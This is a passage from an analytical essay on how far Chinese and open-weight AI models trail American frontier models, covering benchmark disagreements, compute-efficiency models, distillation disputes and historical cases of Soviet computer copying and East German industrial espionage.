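The estimates above differ partly because they cover different followers, dates and fields, but estimates also differ for the same model on the same date. For DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, evaluators' estimates of the trailing lag range from two to eight months.

| Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Comparable American model | Trailing lag (months) |
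|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results, as CAISI reads them | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| UK AISI, simulated network attack | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
| CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 |

Much of the spread comes from who chose the tests and whether the developer could see them in advance. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its own report. CAISI committed to its list before it had any results and included two non-public benchmarks, the programming test PortBench and a set of visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On PortBench, they scored 44 and 78 percent.

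A public benchmark's questions can end up in the training data by accident. A developer can also train a model on similar tasks, which raises its score without making it much better at anything else. Epoch AI suspects that followers do this more than leaders, because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests.

A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured how long after the first closed model an open one crossed each of a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The gap had been smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had since grown on both kinds of benchmark. The two sets have no tests in common, so this shared trend is probably real, even though the true size of the gap is uncertain.

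Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often avoid a Chinese developer's own servers and test a copy of the model hosted by another company. If that company has set the model up badly, the model's scores will be too low. This is less of a concern with CAISI's results, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on hardware it controlled and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. CAISI's weighting is more questionable. It counts five fields equally but used only one test for hacking and one for abstract reasoning, so those two tests, on which V4 Pro did badly, make up two fifths of the total.

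A follower can also be level in one field and far behind in another. In July 2026 Kimi K3 rose above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluation company Arena's front-end coding tests, in which models build the visible part of a website. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) took this as a sign that the American lead was almost gone. scaling01 notes that the scores Moonshot published, taken at face value, also suggest that Kimi K3 had caught up with American models launched between 7 and 49 days before it.

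But Kimi K3 trailed the strongest models in hacking. In ExploitBench, a model tries to build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the strongest models took full control of the program in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment reports these gaps in capability but gives no figure in months.

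### Percentages are not months

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the Chinese shortfall at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent by October. Each figure is a kind of capability gap, but the decline does not necessarily mean that the gap will reach zero.

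Benchmark scores cannot go above 100 percent, so as the leader and follower both approach that limit, the difference between their scores shrinks even if the leader's capability lead does not. We can use the ECI formula to calculate how much it shrinks, for example on a benchmark with the difficulty and slope of WeirdML, with the follower always eight ECI points behind the leader.

| Leader's ECI | Follower's ECI | Leader's score | Follower's score | Difference (percentage points) |
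|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 142 | 59% | 43% | 16 |
| 175 | 167 | 91% | 85% | 6.5 |
| 190 | 182 | 97% | 95% | 2.3 |

If the leader gains a steady 14 points a year, the follower is about seven months behind in every row. Someone who read only the last column would mistakenly conclude that the follower had almost caught up.

A gap measured in percentage points also depends heavily on the benchmark. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond and 33 points behind on ARC-AGI-2, though the number of months between the two models was the same.

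Chinese models probably improved relative to American ones when Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell. The figure dropped by a third within a month, too fast for a gradual approach to the ceiling, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 that month. But a 6 percent gap can correspond to a lag of one month or ten, depending on how hard the tests are and how fast the frontier is moving.

### Counting from completion

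Nearly all the figures so far use release dates, but a developer has a model for some time before the public does. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 42 days before its announcement. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Epoch AI warns that its estimates may be too low because the leading closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

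Suppose the leader releases a model *a* months after finishing it, and the follower releases its match *b* months after finishing that. If M is the matching time from release to release, then

matching time from completion to completion = M + a − b

For GPT-4, M is 14 months and *a* is about seven months, so DeepSeek-V2, which matched GPT-4, appeared about 21 months after OpenAI finished it. The true matching time is those 21 months minus the time DeepSeek held V2 before releasing it.

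OpenAI's o3 is a milder case. Epoch AI's table lists o3's publication date as 20 December 2024, 117 days before its release. If the model OpenAI released in April 2025 was essentially the one it had shown in December, Kimi K2.5 took 13 months to match it rather than 9.4.

The same correction applies to the trailing lag on the day of a match, since the two are then equal. A stronger model that the leader is still using only internally leaves the trailing lag unchanged but widens the capability gap. On 24 February 2026, the best public American model on the ECI was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6, and the best Chinese or open-weight model was Kimi K2.5 at 148.2, a gap of just over eight points. Counting Mythos Preview, at scaling01's estimate of 161, widens the gap to almost 13 points, so for six weeks the public figure left out about a third of Anthropic's actual lead.

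Followers also hold models back, so *b* is probably above zero, but it is probably smaller than *a*, which would make the release-to-release figures somewhat too short. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but planned to release the weights only by 27 July, and it must have spent some time testing the model before the launch. For the two delays to cancel in the case of GPT-4, however, DeepSeek would have had to hold V2 back for seven months while other open-weight models were competing for the same users. A follower that wants attention has good reason to publish quickly, and it may do less safety testing.

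It is harder to say whether this distorts the trend. Recent matches could look quick only because Anthropic and OpenAI now spend longer on safety testing than Moonshot and Z.ai do, but Cloutier and colleagues argue that long delays are not new. Even if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, as they assume, it released Fable 5 after 114 days, about half of GPT-4's delay. Counting from the end of training would therefore make the fall in matching times since GPT-4 steeper, though this comparison rests on only two models.

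## Why can followers match old models quickly without closing the gap?

Since late 2024, followers have matched most leading models within five to ten months, yet they are still about half a year behind. The gap persists because the advances that make an old model cheaper to build usually also let the leader build a better one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of this idea, relating spending to performance.

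### One improvement, two effects

Suppose a developer spends i dollars on computing power to train an AI model. The price and speed of chips determine how many operations the money buys, b = f_h(i). The quality of the training methods determines how well the finished model performs, p = f_a(b). Combining the two gives

p = f_c(i), where f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i))

Pilz and colleagues call f_c compute efficiency. It rises over time because chips get cheaper and methods improve, so the same spending yields a better model each year. By their figures, the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, while better methods halved every nine months the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition.

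When performance is plotted against spending, progress shifts the whole curve up and to the left. The horizontal shift is the access effect, where a given level of performance costs less, and the vertical shift is the performance effect, where a given budget buys more performance. Both effects describe the same shift, so a discovery that lets a small developer build last year's best model for a tenth of the price also lets the leader get more performance from its much larger budget.

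The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar example for language models. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and a recent program called nanochat produces a model that does equally well on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. The essay's rough guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6 to this 600-fold fall, better training data 8, better learning algorithms 5, and software tuned to the chips 2.5. Over the same period, OpenAI moved from GPT-2 to the GPT-5 series.

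Pilz and colleagues illustrate the combined result with three actors: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with some new ability, X. As efficiency rises, the large investor gets X first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual gets X, the large investor and the company have models with abilities well beyond it.

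The same reasoning gives a formula for the matching time. Suppose the leader trains with k times as much computation as the follower, both keep their computation constant, and better methods, which both can use, divide the computation needed for any given level by c each year. The follower can match today's leading model once the requirement has fallen by a factor of k, which takes

M = ln k / ln c years

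For a leader with ten times the follower's computation, this gives:

| Yearly fall in the computation needed (c) | Matching time (months) |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 |
| 10 times | 12 |
| 16 times | 10 |
| 60 times | 7 |

The leader uses the same improvements to build new models, so the trailing lag is also constant and equal to M, as in the case of equal speeds. Faster progress shortens this lag, but only a smaller k, meaning a smaller difference in computation, can bring it towards zero.

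Pilz and colleagues go on to relax three assumptions in the three-actor example. The first is that each developer's spending stays constant, when leaders have raised theirs faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. If k grows from 10 to 20 while c is 10, the matching time rises from 12 months to almost 16. The second assumption is that everyone uses the same methods. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4, and some leaders also design their own chips. The third is that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. Relaxing it helps followers, because they can learn from the leader's models.

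Pilz and colleagues make an exception for tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so extra computation now gains almost nothing, and smaller developers can catch up. Better performance can also stop being useful. A voice-controlled device that only has to understand a fixed set of commands doesn't benefit from a model that knows rarer words. A leader that has lost its technical advantage may still keep its customers, for instance because it has built its models into products they already use. In direct contests such as financial trading, even a tiny remaining advantage can be worth a lot.

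### How fast does an old level get cheaper?

Estimates of c in a survey by Epoch AI vary widely. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 64. Their data ran from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In a December 2025 analysis, the researcher Aaron Scher found that the computation needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

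One reason for the difference is that Scher set out to measure catch-up algorithmic progress, the fall in the computation needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Frontier algorithmic progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods, for a given amount of computation. Catch-up may be faster because a follower can train on text generated by existing models and knows that the target is attainable. It is also easier to measure, because it can be measured using existing models. Measuring frontier progress properly requires estimating how well old methods would have done with far more computation than anyone gave them at the time.

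Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training computation with scores on the Artificial Analysis index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks, for models dated from March 2023 to September 2025. For each multiple of five points on the index, Scher found the models that reached that score with less computation than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The slope of each line shows how fast the computation needed for that score fell. The median rate was a factor of 16 a year. An average that gave more weight to the scores with better data was a factor of 57 a year.

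Two Alibaba models make the higher figure easier to believe. Scher estimates that Qwen2.5-72B took 8.6 × 10^24 operations to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about an eleventh as many and was more capable. If the compute needed fell 57-fold a year, an elevenfold reduction would take just over seven months.

The rates for individual lines vary widely, though, from 2 times a year to almost 30,000. The highest is for the 45-point line, which starts with Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less computation by Epoch AI's estimate. xAI had probably trained its model inefficiently, since nobody had made discoveries that large in a week. Epoch AI gives a similar example in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth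 of the computation. At that rate, efficiency would improve more than 200 million times in a year.

One critic argued that Scher's results came mainly from Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which are widely seen as having made up for inefficient methods with more computation. Those models are easier to catch up with than Claude or GPT. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the two models did not drive the result, but still thought 57 to 44 was a large change from removing so little data, and preferred the median. That seems right. Scher also conceded that leaving out closed models such as o1, whose training computation is unknown, could make progress look too fast. If o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less computation, as Scher thinks plausible, the line should not have started with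 Grok 3. The critic agreed that starting from models like Grok was a problem, but expected the missing closed models to make most estimates too low.

The critic also pointed out that newer models may score higher partly because they were tuned for benchmarks or because test questions leaked into their training data. Scher accepted both as important limitations and had no correction for them.

Scher and the critic disagreed more about reasoning models, which do better partly because they spend more computation each time someone uses them. Counting only training costs makes these models seem cheaper than they are. Scher replied that reasoning is a real advance in method, like earlier changes in network design, and that running a model on a single task usually costs little. In one study, a language model developed working software exploits for about $24 each. The critic answered that running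 costs matter for the harder tasks that models are only now becoming useful for. Scher's argument applies best to someone who needs a model to do a few dangerous things, while the critic's applies best to a company serving millions of customers.

Scher and the critic ended up with similar forecasts. Scher expected the computation needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an efficient model from September 2025, to fall by a factor of 20 in a year, and the critic expected a factor of about 13. Scher's 80 percent interval for the yearly factor was 2 to 200. Epoch AI's best guess, counting all stages of training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an interval from 2 to 50. In the 2025 paper behind the ECI, Ho and a different group of colleagues got a median of about 10 from a method like Scher's, but they considered it unreliable and preferred a statistical model that gave 6.

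If c is between 10 and 20, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computation should take 9 to 12 months to match a model, which is somewhat longer than most matches since 2024 have taken. Growth in the followers' own computation could explain the difference. If c is 10, a follower that also triples its computation every year would need eight months.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that improvements to the learning algorithm have cut the computation needed for training by less than a factor of ten since 2018. That estimate excludes the transformer, the network design nearly all language models have used since then, and one correction to how developers balance model size against data. The essay attributes much of the remaining progress to better data, including text written by stronger models, and some to the growing scale of training. In an experiment described by Epoch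 AI, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design, in a training run of 10^15 operations, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. As developers train larger models, this growing advantage looks like new algorithmic progress, even when the algorithm hasn't changed.

Extending that result to frontier models means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude, so the exact size of the effect is doubtful. But if the result holds, part of the measured progress mainly benefits whoever trains the largest models. Followers can benefit much more from the part that comes from data, especially data produced by the leader's own models.

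### Competing with a tenth of the computation

A tenfold disadvantage is realistic. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The essay considers three ways a follower might make up for this: inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, and training on the leader's outputs. Only the first could put a follower ahead, since the other two depend on what the leader has already done. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than it helps the leader.

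Followers also invent new methods. DeepSeek developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, and GRPO, which reduces the computation needed to train a model by trial and error. A shortage of chips may even encourage bold ideas, because a failed experiment wastes less computation when training runs are small. But testing ideas also takes computation, and experiments account for most of AI developers' spending on computation. Some methods that work in small tests fail in large ones, so leaders are better placed to find out which methods work at scale. Leaders can also pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of computing power, produced the transformer, the scaling laws that relate a model's size and data to its performance, and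 the first reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore expects leaders, if anything, to invent faster than followers.

Copying has worked quickly in some cases. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, several developers built their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and its self-described speculative guess for o1 is ten times that.

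A follower that learned a new method on the day the leader released it would still have to train a model. If that took three months, the follower would fall about 3.5 ECI points behind at the frontier's recent pace. It would probably also need time to get the method working. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computation for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't spared them much research.

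Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1 and tied with it on the Progress Index. If a large training run takes about three months, Moonshot must have begun the main run before Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Moonshot might have used Fable 5.1's outputs late in training, but most of the progress must have come from its own work or from earlier models.

Methods also spread from followers to leaders, particularly when followers publish their weights and papers. Leading developers read the academic literature, and other American companies use Chinese models directly. The coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its agent Composer 2, and Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, as Fortune (2026) reported.

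Distillation seems to help followers most. A follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This takes surprisingly little data. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

How much computation distillation saves is less clear. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other techniques, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Since the other techniques also helped, Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper limit for distillation in that case. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. Savings on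 a single benchmark can reach several hundredfold or more, but they don't extend to everything a model can do.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models of several sizes, and the smaller ones lost more of R1's performance. The comparison here uses competition mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Weights used per token (billions) | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
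| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B model scores nearly as high as its teacher in mathematics but more than 22 points lower in science. A small model can apparently learn a narrow skill much more easily than broad knowledge.

A leader can also keep its best model private or sell it only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. And imitation alone is unlikely to make a model good at long tasks in varied settings. Developers usually build that ability by training the model on its own successes and failures, which requires a lot of computation and many practice tasks.

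Above all, distillation needs an existing model as its teacher. It lets a developer reach an existing level with less computation, but it does not raise the highest level anyone can reach, so it shortens a follower's lag behind the frontier without ending it. Leaders benefit too, since they distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap in computation several times smaller but does not eliminate it. If distillation cuts the computation a follower needs by a factor of four, for example, a 2.5-fold gap remains, and with c at 10 the matching time falls from 12 months to about five, not counting the training run. This may count some of the benefit twice, because estimates of c already include some distilled models.

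### How much have Chinese developers distilled?

Through much of 2026, American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic called distillation legitimate and widely used, but objected to rivals doing it in breach of its terms. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

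In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Fable 5 in this way to build Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS", the time between Fable 5's public release on 1 July and Kimi K3's launch (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Fifteen days is too short to train such a model from scratch, but a developer can add distilled data near the end of training, and Anthropic had also sold Fable 5 for three days in June. Xian's reply also does not rule out that Moonshot had used older Claude models.

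In a joint advisory on 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. Its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, as Chen and Li (2026) reported for the state-run Global Times in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation on 30 September, according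 to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

Other observers credit better engineering. Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, that Chinese developers had found much more efficient ways to compute attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of a text to all the others. Burke thinks American limits on chip exports pushed them to do so. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes an analyst who found "genuine algorithmic innovations" in Kimi K3. The article also reports that its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, sometimes referred to itself as Claude, a sign that its training data included Claude's outputs.

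Both explanations are probably partly right. More efficient attention reduces the cost of training and running a model, while distillation supplies examples of good answers to train it on. The accusations establish that large-scale distillation was possible, and the details Anthropic gave make it likely that it happened, but they don't show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it. The public numbers don't fully support the agencies' use of the word "core".

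How far a follower stays behind depends a great deal on the balance between copying and inventing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". That would follow if Chinese developers only distilled. A developer that also invents better methods could in principle overtake the leader, though the leader can adopt those methods too if the developer publishes them.

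### Will the gap close or widen?

Diminishing returns could narrow the capability gap without necessarily shortening the lag in months. Pilz and colleagues note that if each increase in spending adds less performance than the last, the leader's advantage shrinks as efficiency rises. But in the formula above, the lag M depends only on the difference in computation and the speed at which methods improve. If each tenfold increase in effective computation (operations adjusted for better methods) adds fewer points than the one before, the leader and the follower both slow down and the distance between them in points shrinks, but the follower still reaches each level M months later until capability stops rising altogether.

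There is no sign of a general slowdown in the ECI, where the frontier has gained points more than twice as fast since September 2024 as it did before reasoning models. Saturation is more plausible for particular uses. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle around 75 percent of the engineering tasks it tracks "reasonably well", at a fifth of the American models' cost. For those tasks, having a better model may hardly matter.

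A smaller difference in computation would shorten the lag itself, and for China this depends largely on chips. Chinese developers can smuggle them, rent them through cloud services abroad or buy more from domestic manufacturers. DeepSeek tried to train V4 on Ascend chips from China's Huawei, failed and went back to chips from the American company Nvidia, which delayed the model significantly, according to Lawfare. It did use Huawei chips to run the finished model. But Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips, so training on them seems possible. China would also have to make enough of them, and Epoch AI thinks its chances of catching up in chip production improve over longer periods.

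The gap could widen under the same formula. American companies are building data centres that will each cost tens of billions of dollars and contain millions of chips, while export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. If this raises k, the matching time rises too. Leaders could also restrict access to their best models, which would make distillation harder. They can also run more copies of those models to speed up their own research.

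Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that the gap in computing power had not changed much, and that this was why the gap in capability hadn't either. It thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and was less sure about the longer run. The chip argument seems the strongest reason to expect the gap to close, but chip factories take years to build, so in the near term the gap looks somewhat more likely to widen than to close. A breakthrough by a follower could change that, particularly if the leaders were slow to copy it.

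Z.ai's Tang Jie told Musk in June that a Chinese rival to Fable 5 would not take long. Tang had also said, before Epoch AI's essay appeared, that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be "actually widening". Both remarks could be right, because a Chinese lab could match Fable 5 soon while American labs move further ahead.

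## What happened when earlier latecomers copied a moving technology?

Chinese developers would not be the first to match a leader's older products while staying behind its newest ones. The Soviet Union built working equivalents of IBM's main computers in the 1970s but remained years behind IBM. East Germany stole Western industrial secrets for two decades but never came close to West German productivity. By then, two American economists had explained why a follower that copies can stay behind indefinitely.

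### Two models of a follower

In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) set out to explain why education pays. American farmers with more schooling took up new techniques sooner, and Nelson and Phelps argued that this advantage matters only if new techniques keep arriving. Their models track two levels of technology. T is the level producers would reach if they adopted every known technique at once, and A is the level they reach in practice. T grows at a constant rate λ:

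T(t) = T₀e^(λt)

The same equations work if T is a leading country or company and A is a follower that adopts its techniques.

In the simpler model, the follower copies everything after a fixed delay of w years:

A(t) = T(t − w)

The delay is a trailing lag and, because A grows as fast as T, also the matching time. Education shortens the delay. Faster progress at the frontier leaves it unchanged but widens the gap in level between A and T, since T/A = e^(λw). Nelson and Phelps were not satisfied with this model, partly because in it producers wait equally long no matter how profitable the new techniques are.

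In their other model, the follower's speed depends on how far behind it is:

dA/dt = Φ(T − A)

Here Φ is the absorption rate, which rises with education. Dividing both sides by A shows that the follower grows at a rate of Φ(T − A)/A. If it is far behind, this is more than λ, so it gains on the frontier. As it gets closer, it has less left to copy, and its growth slows. If it gets too close, it grows more slowly than the frontier and slips back. The gap therefore settles at the point where both grow at the same rate, Φ(T − A)/A = λ, which gives

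(T − A)/A = λ/Φ

The lasting proportional gap equals the frontier's growth rate divided by the follower's absorption rate, Φ. Faster absorption narrows the gap, but the gap closes only if the frontier stops moving.

Suppose Φ is 0.2 a year and the frontier grows by 5 percent a year. The frontier then stays 25 percent above the follower. If the frontier's growth doubles to 10 percent, the gap eventually doubles to 50 percent, but the lag in years falls only slightly. At the old rate, the frontier took ln(1.25)/0.05, or 4.5 years, to cover the 25 percent. At the new rate, it takes ln(1.5)/0.10, or 4.1 years, to cover the 50 percent. If the follower had instead stayed a fixed 4.5 years behind, the gap would have grown from 25 to 56 percent.

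We can also use the model to see what a single act of copying achieves. Suppose that, with the frontier growing by 5 percent, the follower copies everything overnight, so that A equals T. Nelson and Phelps's solution for A then gives

A/T = 0.8 + 0.2e^(−0.25t)

The follower falls from 100 percent of the frontier level back towards 80 percent, where it was before. Its technology never gets worse, but the follower loses half of its relative gain in 2.8 years, or in 2.3 years if the frontier grows by 10 percent. To stay closer permanently, it has to keep copying or learn to absorb techniques faster.

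Nelson and Phelps call both models "excessively simple". In both, the follower never invents anything, and in the example above the copied technology doesn't help it learn. These assumptions make copying a technology once look less useful than it might be.

### The Soviet copy of the IBM System/360

IBM announced the System/360 in 1964 and delivered the first machines in 1965. It was a family of computers of different sizes that ran the same programs, so a customer could move to a larger machine without rewriting them. IBM had built more than 35,000 of the machines by 1970, according to *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979). Meanwhile, Soviet factories were making many different computers, most of which could not run each other's programs.

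On 27 January 1967, a Soviet commission recommended adopting the architecture of IBM's System/360, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. A computer's architecture is the set of instructions and data formats its programs rely on, so a Soviet machine with IBM's architecture could run IBM's software. The government assigned the first models to design institutes that December. In 1969 Bashir Rameev, who had designed the Soviet Ural computers, argued for following a similar British or German system instead, because its makers were willing to help. The minister in charge and his advisers settled on IBM in December 1969, and Rameev left the project.

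The real Soviet decision to follow the System/360 may have come much earlier, at about the time IBM announced it. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, a RAND journal, wrote that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the decision almost exactly ten years before.

The first Soviet version, the ES-1020, passed its tests in 1971. The factory built a small batch but took the machines back for redesign within two months. Six of the seven planned models were shown in Moscow in May 1973. By then the programme, known as Ryad, also involved several of the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* noted that the Soviet Union had hoped to save time and money by following IBM, but estimated that the programme was at least three years behind schedule. Goodman points out that the work took as long as IBM's original development.

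IBM had meanwhile moved on to the System/370. The Ryad designers first met in July 1972 to discuss a second series, which they designed to run the System/370's software. They completed its main models in 1977 and 1978.

Dates in Goodman's history make it possible to compare this delay with earlier ones.

| Step | In the West | In the Soviet Union | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-program computer | EDSAC, Britain (1949) | MESM (1951) | 2 |
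| Transistors instead of vacuum tubes | Philco S-2000 (1958) | M-220 (late 1964) | 6 |
| Integrated circuits in larger computers | RCA Spectra 70/45 (late 1965) | Medium-sized machines (1972–73) | 7 |
| System/360 architecture | IBM (1965) | ES-1020 (1971) | 6 |

The delay was about six years both before and after the Soviet Union began following IBM's architecture, which looks more like Nelson and Phelps's fixed delay than like catching up. However, the milestones are not strictly comparable, and the M-220 was a successor to a machine the Soviet military used, not the first Soviet computer with transistors.

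Goodman thought the policy left Soviet designers dependent, with "little choice but to wait and see" what the Americans did before deciding on their next step, and that they repeated mistakes Western engineers had already made. But he also thought Ryad had greatly improved on earlier Soviet computing. In *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers*, Davis and Goodman (1978) similarly described the machines as backward by Western and Japanese standards but of considerable technological and economic importance.

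Two engineers who helped lead the project have defended the decision. In *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers*, Levin argues that nobody in the Soviet Union was seriously trying to write comparable system software, so adopting IBM's was the quickest way to get it. In the second part of the essay, Levin rejects the charge of "direct copying" because Soviet engineers took only the architecture and designed the circuits themselves. Goodman agrees that they did not reproduce IBM's components. But Levin concedes that the machines were unreliable, that systems with many display terminals came only in 1985–87, and that later work on the most powerful models had no practical results.

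Victor Przhijalkovskiy, who became Ryad's chief designer in 1977, points out that Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi also chose to build IBM-compatible computers. In the second part of *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, he blames the gap on Soviet components. Designing a computer took at least three years, so its main components were out of date by the time a customer received it. The best evidence for this explanation is the Polish ES-1032, which had the same architecture but used chips from the American company Texas Instruments. Its processor, memory and channels fitted into one cabinet, while the Soviet models needed three. The Polish designers also used better circuit boards and newer memory, but those too are differences in components.

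This is a good reason to think IBM's architecture did not hold the Soviet machines back. Copying did not create the gap either, since Goodman describes the American lead as already overwhelming by the mid-1960s. His complaint about dependence is harder to dismiss, because a designer who waits for IBM's next machine before starting work will finish after IBM does, however good the components are.

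### East German espionage

Nobody can say how far behind Soviet computing would have been without IBM's designs. East Germany's case is easier to study because the Stasi, its secret police, kept a database of the information its informants sent from the West. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the database to estimate how East German industry would have done without the spying.

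Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 working paper of the same title describes the database, which lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information received between 1968 and 1989 from almost 3,000 informants. The median informant supplied four items, while the most productive, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, supplied 5,344. Glitz and Meyersson used the Stasi's keywords to assign the items to 16 sectors of industry. About two thirds of the items they could assign concerned computers, electronics and office equipment.

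They measured each sector's total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They then tested whether sectors that received more stolen information relative to their output over three years narrowed their productivity gap with West Germany more over the next three. They adjusted for patent applications in both countries (a proxy for research spending), the initial gap, lasting differences between sectors, and anything that affected all sectors in the same year.

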